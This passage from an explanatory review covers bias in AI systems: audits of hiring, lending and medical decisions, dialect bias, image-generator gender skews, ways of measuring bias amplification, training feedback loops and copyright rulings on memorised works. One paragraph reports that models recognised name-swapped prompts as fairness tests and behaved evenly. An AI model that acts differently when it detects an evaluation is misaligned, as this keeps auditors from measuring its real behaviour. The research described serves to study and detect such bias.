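| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 |

None of the 13 newer models reliably favoured white applicants. Seven clearly favoured Black applicants, and two others did so by margins that could be chance given the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. However, the only older model is GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, so the claim that the bias reversed between generations depends on that one model.

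Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested more recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients, changing only the names. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white names and those of other groups showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions was −0.2 points, with a 95% range of −0.5 to +0.2. That range rules out a gap as large as the one in the field experiment.

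A null result is useful only if the test could have found a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting disparities in the rankings of emergency patients. They measured a planted effect of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect effects of 0.10 or less. In the hiring rankings, applicants gained 0.11 places from being listed first, which was more than any measured effect of race, though not reliably more.

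Models may also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the same application under four names and later asked what the request was for. The models usually identified it as a fairness test. They ranked the four equally every time, but also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The researchers therefore relied on disguised ranking tasks in which qualifications also varied. In open-ended answers, the models identified only 2% of these as fairness tests, and the rankings still showed no reliable racial bias.

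Lending audits have found much larger gaps in small models. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four open models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. One version had the original neighbourhood's figures, and the other had those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. For applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the versions with the mostly white neighbourhood's figures. Mistral 7B showed almost no gap in decisions, but when it denied both versions, it usually listed more reasons for the minority neighbourhood, which would give an applicant more problems to fix before reapplying.

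Instructions to be fair didn't reliably help, and some widened the gaps. The prompt gave the percentage of minority residents in each neighbourhood, which is a much more direct cue than a name. A lender could leave that figure out, though other details might still reveal the neighbourhood.

Llama 3.1 8B gave Black job applicants the largest advantage of any model in Gao and colleagues' audit, yet it showed the largest bias against minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage audit. A single overall bias score for this model would therefore be meaningless. An audit has to use the same task and the same kind of cue as the system it checks.

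In medicine, it is often unclear which group a difference favours. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an audit in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with identical clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. More care can help patients, but an unnecessary psychiatric assessment can also stigmatise them. These prompts stated the patient's group, so the results don't contradict Vohra and Ravikiran's finding that names made no reliable difference in emergency cases.

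### Does post-training hide bias or remove it?

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than their post-training. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison, using two versions of Llama 3 70B with the same initial training. The model agreed with openly stated racial stereotypes 49.6% of the time before post-training and 8.1% afterwards. But in a word-association test, the share of answers linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would score 50%.

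The apparent increase in hidden bias after post-training depended on the words used. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model linked the Black names with the negative items only 38.5% of the time. The model's internal activity suggested that it was processing "black" and "white" as colours. Sun and colleagues argue that the model's safeguards don't take effect unless it represents the words as races. In a smaller version of the model, replacing the internal activity for the two words with activity from a phrase about race reduced biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%.

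A model that reads "black" as a colour may instead be reproducing the word's association with gloom and evil in many English phrases that have nothing to do with people. The test with names is better evidence about racial bias, and it suggests that the post-trained model had overcorrected. Some of Bai and colleagues' strongest results also used the word "black", so they are ambiguous in the same way. Bai and colleagues found less bias with African and Arab names, and none with Asian or Hispanic names.

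Dialect provides stronger evidence for the claim that post-training hides bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, rate each tweet in 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated African American English as less articulate by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and rated it less favourably on nearly every other trait. When they rated both versions of a tweet side by side, DeepSeek-V3's average gap grew by about half.

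Kondapally and colleagues also report that naming the dialect often increased the bias, contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' findings. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled the dialect of a particular tweet. But when the tweets were rated separately, the label reduced the bias in two of the three models.

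Post-training may favour standard English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research on reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training. These models often gave texts in African American English lower scores than other texts, and were about 4% less accurate on the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the same ratings to the African American English and standard English versions of a tweet, but this reduced the gap in ratings for only about half of the traits.

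The evidence doesn't support a general rule that post-training only hides bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred white names in hiring, but newer post-trained models show no such preference or the opposite one. Gao and colleagues attribute this to changes in post-training, which is plausible, but they did not test the models without post-training. The dialect bias survived post-training in every model tested, the newest of which dates from 2024. We don't know whether it persists in the models that passed Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, because that audit used only names.

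### Pictures of people at work

Image generators have often shown a smaller share of women in a job than the actual share. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four generations of Stable Diffusion to make 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, then used software to classify each person's apparent gender. Women make up, on average, about 50% of American workers in these occupations.

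| Model | Pictures showing men | Shortfall of women compared with workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points |

Women are 82% of social workers but only 22% of those drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the models did not simply exaggerate existing majorities. Women are 48% of scientists but at most 18% of those drawn by any of the models. For the ten occupations usually associated with women, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. These results are more consistent with a general tendency to draw men than with stereotypes about each job.

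SDXL may have done poorly partly because the test generated pictures at half the width and height the model was designed for. Gupta and Brown also report that newer models were more sensitive to wording. The share of men varied across five neutral phrasings by an average of 9.6 points in the oldest model and 13.3 in the newest. This finding is weak because, with only 20 pictures per phrasing, chance alone could produce a spread of up to 11 points.

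Evidence on newer commercial generators is thinner. Gupta and Brown report that 68.5% of GPT-image-1's pictures showed men in the five most stereotyped occupations, compared with 84.5% for Stable Diffusion. They generated only 100 pictures with GPT-image-1, so the share cannot be exactly 68.5%, and the comparison is at best a rough guide. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that OpenAI's DALL·E favoured women. They noticed that OpenAI was changing users' prompts before passing them to the image model, which may explain the result. Rewriting prompts changes the pictures but not the image model's own associations.

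### Gemini's historical pictures

Correcting for bias can create new errors. In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini for a German soldier of 1943, and some of the pictures showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also drew America's Founding Fathers as people of colour. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people while working on a fix. The company said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong.

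Showing a range of people is reasonable for the prompt "a doctor", which leaves the doctor's identity open. A prompt about the German army in 1943 specifies a time and place, so the historical record limits who could plausibly appear. Nazi Germany persecuted people because of their race, and Gemini's pictures hid that.

Overcorrection can also happen with modern subjects. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) reports that when Google's Imagen 4.0 drew software engineers from an ordinary prompt, all were white men. With a prompt meant to increase diversity, 90% were women and only 10% were white. Each prompt produced only ten pictures, so the percentages are imprecise, but the change is too large to be chance. In earlier generators, by contrast, prompts asking for the reverse of a stereotype had limited effect, according to a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues cited in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral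 People* (2026).

### Separating added bias from existing differences

If a model's stories show one group as poorer or less healthy than another, the difference may match reality or the model may have added it. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, separates the two by replacing real survey data with a model's output in stages. One example concerns race and monthly marijuana use in the United States:

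1. Keep each person's real race, age, sex, education and income, and have the model supply only whether they use marijuana.
2. Keep their real race, age and sex, and have the model write a story that supplies the rest.
3. Have the model supply everything.

At each stage, Plečko divides the gap between racial groups into three parts. One runs through education and income, and another comes from differences in the groups' ages and sexes. The remainder is called the direct effect. This table compares the survey with Gemma 3 27B at stage 2, and positive figures mean that Black and Hispanic adults use more marijuana than white adults:

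| Part of the gap | Survey | With Gemma's stories | Added by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3.8 points | +4.3 points | +8.1 points |
| Through education and income | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| From age and sex | +1.8 | +6.7 | +4.9 |
| Total | −1.8 | +10.6 | +12.4 |

In the survey, Black and Hispanic adults used slightly less marijuana overall, but in Gemma's stories they used much more. About two-thirds of the added gap is a direct effect of race. The rest comes mostly from Gemma's stories exaggerating the effects of age and sex, since ages and sexes are the same in the survey and the stories. A paired test that changed only a person's race would detect only the direct part.

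Plečko tested ten open models on three American surveys, covering marijuana, diabetes and income. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of the effects that put a group at a disadvantage were larger than in reality, and 7% to 44% were reversed. The method requires a researcher to decide in advance which factors influence which others. The direct effect also includes the influence of everything the survey left out, such as where people live, so finding one in the real data does not prove discrimination.

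Even a reversal that seems to favour a disadvantaged group can be harmful. In the survey, Black and Hispanic adults had a direct risk of diabetes 5.7 points higher than white adults. When Qwen 3.5 27B supplied all the data, their direct risk was 1.8 points lower than that of white adults. A health service that relied on such output could overlook the patients who most need testing.

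## Does a model repeat the bias in its data or enlarge it?

An ideally trained model would be exactly as biased as its training data, but researchers have often found bias amplification, meaning more bias in a model's output than in that data. Part of this amplification is real, but a large part depends on which training examples a researcher counts and how the system picks its outputs.

Comparing a generator's outputs with the workforce, as Gupta and Brown did for Stable Diffusion, can't show whether the generator enlarged a skew in its training data or only copied it.

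### Output share minus training share

The usual measure follows whichever group is the majority in the training data:

amplification = its share of the output − its share of the training data

A negative result means that the model has evened out some of the skew.

In an invented example, a developer trains an image generator on 1,000 captioned pictures of engineers, 40% of which show women. Given the prompt "a photo of an engineer", the generator draws women 25% of the time. Men appear in 60% of the training pictures and 75% of the generated ones, so the amplification is 15 percentage points.

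Now suppose that 600 of the captions mention gender, as in "female engineer at her desk", and 400 do not. Women appear in 288 of the 600 pictures (48%) and in 112 of the 400 (28%). The prompt doesn't mention gender either, so the 400 are a fairer comparison:

| Captions counted | Women in training data | Women in output | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| The 400 without gender words | 28% | 25% | 3 points |

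Both rows cover the same model and pictures. The first row correctly shows how the output differs from the whole collection. The second is better evidence of what the model did with the examples most relevant to the prompt.

### Women cooking

The measure comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied programs that recognise pictures rather than generate them. One program labelled the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. The researchers used about 60,000 photographs of 212 activities.

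Women were the cooks in 67% of the training pictures of cooking. When the program labelled new pictures, it labelled the cook as a woman 84% of the time, an amplification of 17 percentage points. (The paper's summary instead gives 33% and 68%, which are the gaps between women's and men's shares.) For the activity "tuning", men's share rose from 87.8% in the training pictures to 100% in the program's labels.

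The average amplification was 5 points overall and 7.2 points for activities in which one gender already accounted for more than 70%. However, only 46% of the activities showed any amplification.

A likely cause is that the program had to give one answer per picture. If the figure at a stove is blurred, and most people at stoves in the training data are women, "woman" is the best guess every time. Over many pictures, these guesses produce a larger skew than the data has.

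In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found strong evidence for this explanation in a second set of predictions from the same study, about everyday objects. The program had labelled 75.6% of the people as men, although only 71.2% were. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off for answering "man" so that the program gave that answer at the true rate, measured amplification fell from 4 points to 0.1 without retraining. Zhao and colleagues' correction reduced it only to 2.1.

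### Repairs to the measure

Wang and Russakovsky also showed that the original measure can get the direction of a bias wrong. Men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the measure counted ovens as associated with men. But the collection had about two and a half times as many men as women, so 56% was unusually low. The program then named men even less often in pictures with ovens, which enlarged the association with women, but the measure recorded this as a reduction in bias.

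The measure also mixes up two kinds of error. Men's share of pictures with keyboards rose from 70% to 83%, which might mean that the program wrongly detected keyboards in pictures of men or wrongly labelled people near keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two by checking each answer against the true labels. The program had missed keyboards in pictures of men, so the error was in its gender predictions. Their replacement measure gives a separate score for each direction and adjusts for how common each group is overall.

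Other researchers have refined it further. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) extends the measure to several attributes at once. *DPA* (2024) trains a second program to guess one label from another, such as the activity from the person's gender. If the guesses work better on a model's answers than on the true labels, the model has strengthened the link. The score is:

(model bias − dataset bias) / (model bias + dataset bias)

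*OxonFair* (2024), which describes a software toolkit for testing fairness, warns that developers can game a score that counts negative amplification as good. A program that wrongly never applied the label "cooking" to images of women would score very well. The toolkit therefore minimises the size of the change in either direction.

The problem of two directions doesn't arise with image generators, because the prompt fixes the occupation and the model supplies only the gender. The main difficulty is choosing which training pictures to compare with the generated ones.

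### Captions that mention gender

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) examined that choice for Stable Diffusion, whose training pictures and captions are public. For each of 62 occupations, they wrote four short prompts, such as "A photo of a chef at work". They generated 500 pictures per prompt, or 124,000 for each version of the model. For comparison, they sampled 500 training pictures per occupation, all with captions that named the occupation. Software classified the faces as male or female, and it agreed with the majority of human raters on 98% of a 200-picture sample.

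They calculated amplification from the percentage of women in the generated pictures (G) and in the training pictures (T):

|G − 50| − |T − 50|

This measure equals the output share minus the training share when both lean towards the same gender. The researchers left out occupations that switched direction, so the averages don't cover these reversals. Five occupations, including dentist and author, switched in every test.

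The first comparison suggested a large amplification, but it shrank as the captions became more like the prompts. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Training captions compared with the prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt, without gender words | 4.35 |

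Captions stated a person's gender 59.5% of the time, and more often when that gender was unusual for the job. For example, they stated it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The training data as a whole therefore looks more balanced than the subset whose captions, like a prompt that simply asks for a mechanic, don't mention gender.

The captions and prompts also differed in meaning. Some training captions with the word "president" referred to the president of a business association or a basketball team, while Stable Diffusion drew national leaders, often American ones, when asked for the face of a president. Using a random sample of captions therefore meant partly comparing different jobs. To fix this, Seshadri and colleagues used software that scores how similar two texts are and kept the 500 captions closest to each prompt.

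Together, the two corrections removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. For two of the four prompts, the remainder could be due to chance. For "A portrait photo of", 8.72 points remained, and nobody has explained why. The prompt's wording matters, since most attorneys were men in the portraits but women in the images prompted with "at work".

The researchers then used the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure understates the model's tendency to amplify bias, because many of the captions specify a gender and the model drew that gender 98% of the time. The result for captions without gender words is more informative. Amplification there was 2.05 points, which is small but too large to be chance.

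Two weaknesses remain. The software that picked similar captions has its own associations and might select captions attached to stereotyped pictures more often, which would make the amplification look too small. Stable Diffusion also processes its prompts with CLIP, a separate model trained on data that is not public, so some of the skew may come from outside the corpus the researchers searched.

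The study explains where the skew comes from, but somebody who types a short prompt still gets fewer women than the collection as a whole contains. The explanation does change the likely remedy. If the model is mostly copying the pictures with plain captions, a developer could rewrite the training captions to look more like real prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest.

### How sampling enlarges a skew

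A model can learn a proportion exactly and still produce a larger skew, depending on the sampling procedure. Suppose a language model gives "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 30% after some phrase, matching its corpus. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them:

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 84%

| Sampling procedure | "He" | "She" | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
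| Temperature 2 | 60% | 40% | −10 points |
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 30% | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% | +14 |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 0% | +30 |

Researchers who counted only this model's finished texts would find anything from a reduction in bias to a complete absence of women. With an open model, they can avoid this problem by reading the probabilities directly.

A model that always chooses the most likely word follows the same policy as the picture-labelling program did when it had to name one person per photograph. This policy gives the best chance of being right about any single case but badly misrepresents the group as a whole.

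Real text is more complicated than this example because a story may reveal a character's gender through a name, a job or a pronoun, and temperature affects each choice separately. So the table shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

### Sampling settings in image generators

Diffusion models have settings similar to those that control how a language model chooses words. In *How I Met Your Bias* (2026, first released in December 2025), Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues changed these settings without retraining the models. They found that the same model could reduce or enlarge the bias in its data, depending on the settings.

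The clearest effect came from guidance, which controls how closely a picture follows the prompt. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = with prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

Raising the guidance scale, w, usually makes pictures sharper and closer to the prompt but less varied. It tends to push each picture towards a typical member of the class. If nearly all the "young" faces in the training data are women's, a typical young face is a woman's.

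Roos and colleagues tested whether models amplify bias, using handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds and a face collection in which 95% of the young people were women and 95% of the old people were men. Because they knew the proportions in the data, they could measure amplification directly. The models produced a smaller share of stereotyped pictures than the data contained at low guidance and with few steps, and a larger share at high guidance.

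The number of steps also mattered. With the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures that showed men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and generally rose with more steps. Women's share therefore fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. Picture quality stopped improving early on while the skew kept growing, so a developer might be able to use fewer steps with little loss of quality.

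The lawyer test does not show that the model enlarged the bias in its data, because Roos and colleagues did not measure the share of men in comparable training pictures. To explain the effect of steps, they hypothesize that a few large steps cause small errors early on, which send some pictures towards rarer outcomes, and that later steps repair the quality.

It is then unclear which output represents what the model "learned". Roos and colleagues lean towards the result with a very large number of steps, because it follows the model's equations most exactly, but users only get the result with the product's settings. A report of amplification in a diffusion model therefore needs to state the guidance scale and number of steps.

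A network's depth can also affect whether it enlarges a bias. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) describes models trained on handwritten digits, 90% sixes and 10% nines. The shallowest model roughly matched that split, while deeper ones drew too many sixes. Drawing two digits is much simpler than what commercial generators do, but the test shows that a skew can grow even when there are no captions and so no caption mismatch to cause it.

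### Training on a model's own output

A small amplification could become large if developers train new models on the output of older ones. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) worked out when this happens.

One thought experiment uses photographs of health workers who could be either doctors or nurses, with nothing in the picture to tell which. In the existing data, 67% are labeled "nurse". A program that always assigns the most likely label will label every new photograph "nurse". If people add as many of these newly labeled photographs as the collection already had, the share labeled "nurse" rises to 83%, and the next program learns from that larger collection. A program that instead assigns "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time mislabels more photographs, but the share stays at 67%.

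Their condition for stability is that each model's output must stay close to the bias of its own training data. Call the largest allowed difference δ. In each round, people contribute m new human-labelled items and k items labelled by the latest model. However many rounds follow, the expected amplification is at most:

(m + k) / m × δ

A simplified version of the argument shows why. In the long run, a fraction k / (m + k) of the data comes from models, and human labels add no extra bias. If the model's extra bias is B, the data's extra bias is that fraction of B. The next model adds at most δ:

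B = B × k / (m + k) + δ

Solving for B gives the limit. If each model adds 2 points, the total can't exceed 4 points with equal numbers of human and model labels, or 20 points with nine model labels for every human one. Without new human labels, there is no limit.

The result assumes that the photographs stay the same and only the labels come from models. It also assumes that δ does not grow as the dataset grows, which Taori and Hashimoto consider reasonable in most experiments but cannot guarantee.

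They tested the idea in three settings. A classifier for ordinary objects stayed stable. A program that named activities and people, a task like the one Zhao and colleagues had used, started with a large δ, and its gender bias grew quickly. A language model continued prompts likely to produce toxic text, and both toxicity and repetition increased over the rounds. Random sampling was much more stable than beam search. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, includes some of the beam-search text from the language model, GPT-2 Small, and one continuation repeatedly mentions the same bullet hole.

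Taori and Hashimoto also stabilised beam search by overfitting the language model, training it until it fit its training text too closely. This made its output more like a sample from the data. Overfitting also encourages memorisation, so this remedy for growing bias could plausibly increase copying.

### Replacing real pictures with generated ones

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when generated pictures enter a training set in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (This is not the Chen team that studied copying in videos.) They used Stable Diffusion to generate a picture for each caption in two image collections, the larger with 2.8 million images. They then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the real pictures with generated ones and trained new models on each resulting set.

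One type of model learned to match pictures with captions. Half of the 12 comparisons of how it treated people of different gender, age, ethnicity and skin tone showed no clear trend as generated pictures replaced real ones. In picture searches, the gap between age groups widened steadily, the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap between lighter and darker skin tones barely changed.

Chen and colleagues also trained two models to write captions. They removed obvious words about the people shown and scored how well software could guess skin tone from the remaining words. They then subtracted the same score for the original captions. As the share of generated pictures in the training data went from 0% to 100%, the difference rose from 1.1 to 3.1 for one model. For the other, it began and ended at 2.2.

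The mixed results have two possible explanations. First, the real pictures were already heavily skewed, so adding generated pictures with a similar skew would change little. In one part of the larger collection, 3,166 images showed people with lighter skin and 318 showed people with darker skin. Second, Stable Diffusion 1.5 often blurred faces, and a model can't learn much about gender from a blurred face. If blurring helped narrow the gender gap, that benefit should disappear as generators improve.

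### Does bias settle at a fixed level?

Bias can rise or fall when a model repeatedly builds on its own output. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, had a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, write new instructions based on 50 starting ones, then write more from those, for three generations, without retraining it. By one measure, bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 when the starting set had little of it and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 when the set had a lot. They conclude that the output moves towards the model's own level of bias.

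The evidence for a fixed level is weak. A score of 0.080 means that only four of the 50 starting instructions counted as biased, and the high-bias set was still far above the proposed level of 0.11 to 0.13 when the experiment ended. A second measure, which counted stereotyped pairs of pronouns and jobs, rose by 71% for the low-bias set and hardly changed for the high-bias set. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that every loop makes bias worse.

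### "Fairness collapse" in a small model

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with half a billion weights, on 27,752 real biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then wrote replacement biographies, and the researchers retrained it on those for five rounds.

The experiment varied how the model wrote biographies and how it was trained. The model either continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, which left roughly half the text human-written, or wrote a whole new one after seeing three examples. Each round of training either continued from the previous round's model or started afresh. A control group was trained on the real biographies in every round.

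The researchers measured bias by showing the model real biographies it had not trained on and asking it to choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as attorney or paralegal. For each of the 28 professions, they calculated the gap between the model's accuracy for men and for women. They then combined the gaps by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

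| Training text | Gap before the loop | Gap after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Real biographies only | 13.2 points | 12.6 |
| Continued biographies, same model throughout | 13.2 | 19.4 |
| Continued biographies, fresh start each round | 13.2 | 17.9 |
| New biographies, same model throughout | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| New biographies, fresh start each round | 13.2 | 18.9 |

(The control group's first round of training on real biographies counts as its starting point.)

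Extra training alone did not widen the gap in the control group, which is good evidence that the synthetic text did. The fourth row is only a partial exception, because its gap rose to 18.8 after two rounds before shrinking as the model deteriorated. By the end, the model scored 24.6% on a general knowledge test with four choices per question, no better than guessing. The gap between men and women may have shrunk only because the model was losing the ability to tell professions apart.

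Squaring gives the largest gaps most of the weight. In the second row, most of the increase came from two professions. The model initially recognised male attorneys 20.5 points more often than female attorneys, and that gap grew to 49 points. For nurses, the gap in favour of women grew from 9 points to 43. Some other gaps barely changed or shrank.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness deteriorates before general ability does, so bias can grow unnoticed. The first round of the second row's experiment fits this claim, since the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 points while the knowledge score hardly moved. But the gap then stayed level for two rounds while the knowledge score fell by more than six points, and the biggest jump in bias came after that. The control group's knowledge score also fell, from 42.1% to 34.6%, so much of the decline came from repeated training on a small set of biographies.

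The model also became better at predicting text as its bias grew. This is weak evidence that the model had not otherwise degraded, because prediction was measured on each round's own training text, and synthetic biographies may be easier to predict than real ones.

The results come without error ranges. Wang and Russakovsky warn that retraining a model with a different random seed usually changes its fairness more than its accuracy, so differences of a point or two between rounds may be due to chance. A six-point increase while the control group stayed flat is harder to dismiss as chance.

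### How closely the experiments match practice

These loops are harsher than ordinary training in some ways. Proskurina and colleagues replaced all the synthetic text each round, whereas a developer can keep old human writing and add to it. They cite research in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced the general decline in quality. Their training set had about 2 million tokens, while commercial models learn from trillions. A model with half a billion weights may also start to produce stereotyped text sooner than a large one.

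In other ways, practice could be worse than these experiments. Developers don't always know which web pages a model wrote, so they can't be sure how much of their data is human-made, which Taori and Hashimoto's limit depends on. Chen and colleagues' mixtures of real and generated pictures are closer to a future web crawl, but the researchers tested only one round, with about 1/130 of the data used to train the original CLIP model. None of these experiments followed a large commercial model through several generations.

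In real training loops, people also choose which outputs to publish, and developers filter the data they collect and post-train the resulting model. A loop passes on the current models' bias, which may differ from the historical one. If models that favour women in hiring tests write much of the next training corpus, their successors could inherit that preference.

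## When do courts treat a model or its output as a substitute for the original?

The owner of a memorised work can sue under copyright law, which offers no remedy for inherited bias. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than one hundred pending copyright infringement lawsuits over generative AI. Most challenge the use of copyrighted works for training, and a growing number also challenge the models' outputs.

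A model's weights might be a copy of whatever it has memorised. Its output might also compete with the works it trained on, even if no copied passage reaches a user. Courts in Munich and London have disagreed about whether the weights are a copy, while American courts have focused on competition.

### Are a model's weights a copy?

If the weights contain a copy of a novel, the developer infringes copyright by creating the model, unless an exception applies. Every company that downloads the weights makes another copy. Lemley and Cooper point out that this would be true even if no user ever asked for the novel. If the weights contain only information a program could use to assemble the novel, an output might infringe, but the model itself probably would not. US courts can also order infringing copies destroyed, and a developer has no simple way to delete one novel from the weights.

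The American statute defines a copy as an object in which a work is "fixed", so that people can perceive or reproduce it "directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A DVD is a copy even though nobody can watch it without a player. It is much less clear whether a file is a copy if a machine produces the right page from it once in a thousand tries.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models' weights reflect what the models learned from the training data as a whole and don't store particular texts.

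On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI. It held that the lyrics in the outputs were too long and complex to have appeared by chance, so the models must have memorised them. The court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics were stored as probabilities spread over many weights. German law lets developers copy works for automated analysis (text and data mining), but the court held that this exception does not cover keeping a work in the finished model. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users, responsible for the outputs because the prompts were so simple. The judgment was open to appeal. GEMA's case against the song generator Suno, which the same court decided on 31 July 2026, concerned melodies, which have no equivalent of a word-for-word match.

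A week before the ruling on lyrics, the High Court in London reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion. The picture agency Getty Images had sued the model's developer, Stability AI. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts in question. Getty still argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the finished model in Britain.

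The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that an infringing copy could be an electronic file. But she held that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had, so they were not a copy. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The two courts disagreed about principle and had different evidence. The English judge regarded the weights as the product of learned patterns, and the Munich court did not think this ruled out a copy. GEMA could show that ChatGPT reproduced its lyrics. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have involved unlawful copying, whatever the weights contained, so it did not need to show that they contained any particular photograph. Carlini and colleagues extracted about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion, and the owner of one of those images would have had a stronger case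 than Getty.

### A copy only if it is easy to get out

Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if it is "straightforward to extract that work in outputs". They consider this the most likely result under current law but find it unsatisfying, and they suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented the defendants in several of the cases they discuss, including *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, and says he had no clients as of July 2026.

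The test sometimes goes against AI companies. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B almost certainly contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book, because it produced a near-exact copy of the whole novel from a prompt of six tokens. It also reproduced hundreds of pages of *1984* from the first sentence. But when Lemley and Cooper gave it the opening of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, it wrote a new story. That story named the book's hero, James Stark, who was not in the prompt, so the model had learned something about the novel without memorising its text.

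*The Da Vinci Code* is a harder case. The same model appears to have memorised about two-thirds of the book, but only about an eighth would be likely to come out verbatim within 100,000 tries. No statute sets a limit on tries, so whether extracting the text is "straightforward" depends on how many a judge considers reasonable.

Post-training and output filters make a work harder to extract, so the same memorised text might count as a copy in a freely downloadable model but not in a chatbot. A court that follows Lemley and Cooper's prediction would therefore use "copy" more narrowly than researchers use "memorisation".

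The US Copyright Office takes the broader view that works contained in a model's weights are fixed copies, because the weights are themselves fixed in a tangible medium. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cites no case law for this. American judges have rejected the still broader claim that a model is an unlawful adaptation of every work it trained on. According to Lemley and Cooper, they have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it has memorised. Even if a court decided that it is, the copy might be fair use.

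### Three kinds of market harm

Fair use is an American defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the original's potential market or value. Under the first factor, a use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose or adds something new. The fourth factor concerns harm from substitution. A harsh review that quotes a novel may destroy the novel's sales, but that loss doesn't count because the review doesn't substitute for the novel.

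Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on a cookery writer's books. The writer might claim three kinds of harm:

- **A copy that replaces the work.** The chatbot prints her recipes nearly word for word, so people stop buying the books.
- **Lost licence fees.** The developer could have paid her for permission to train on the books, and did not.
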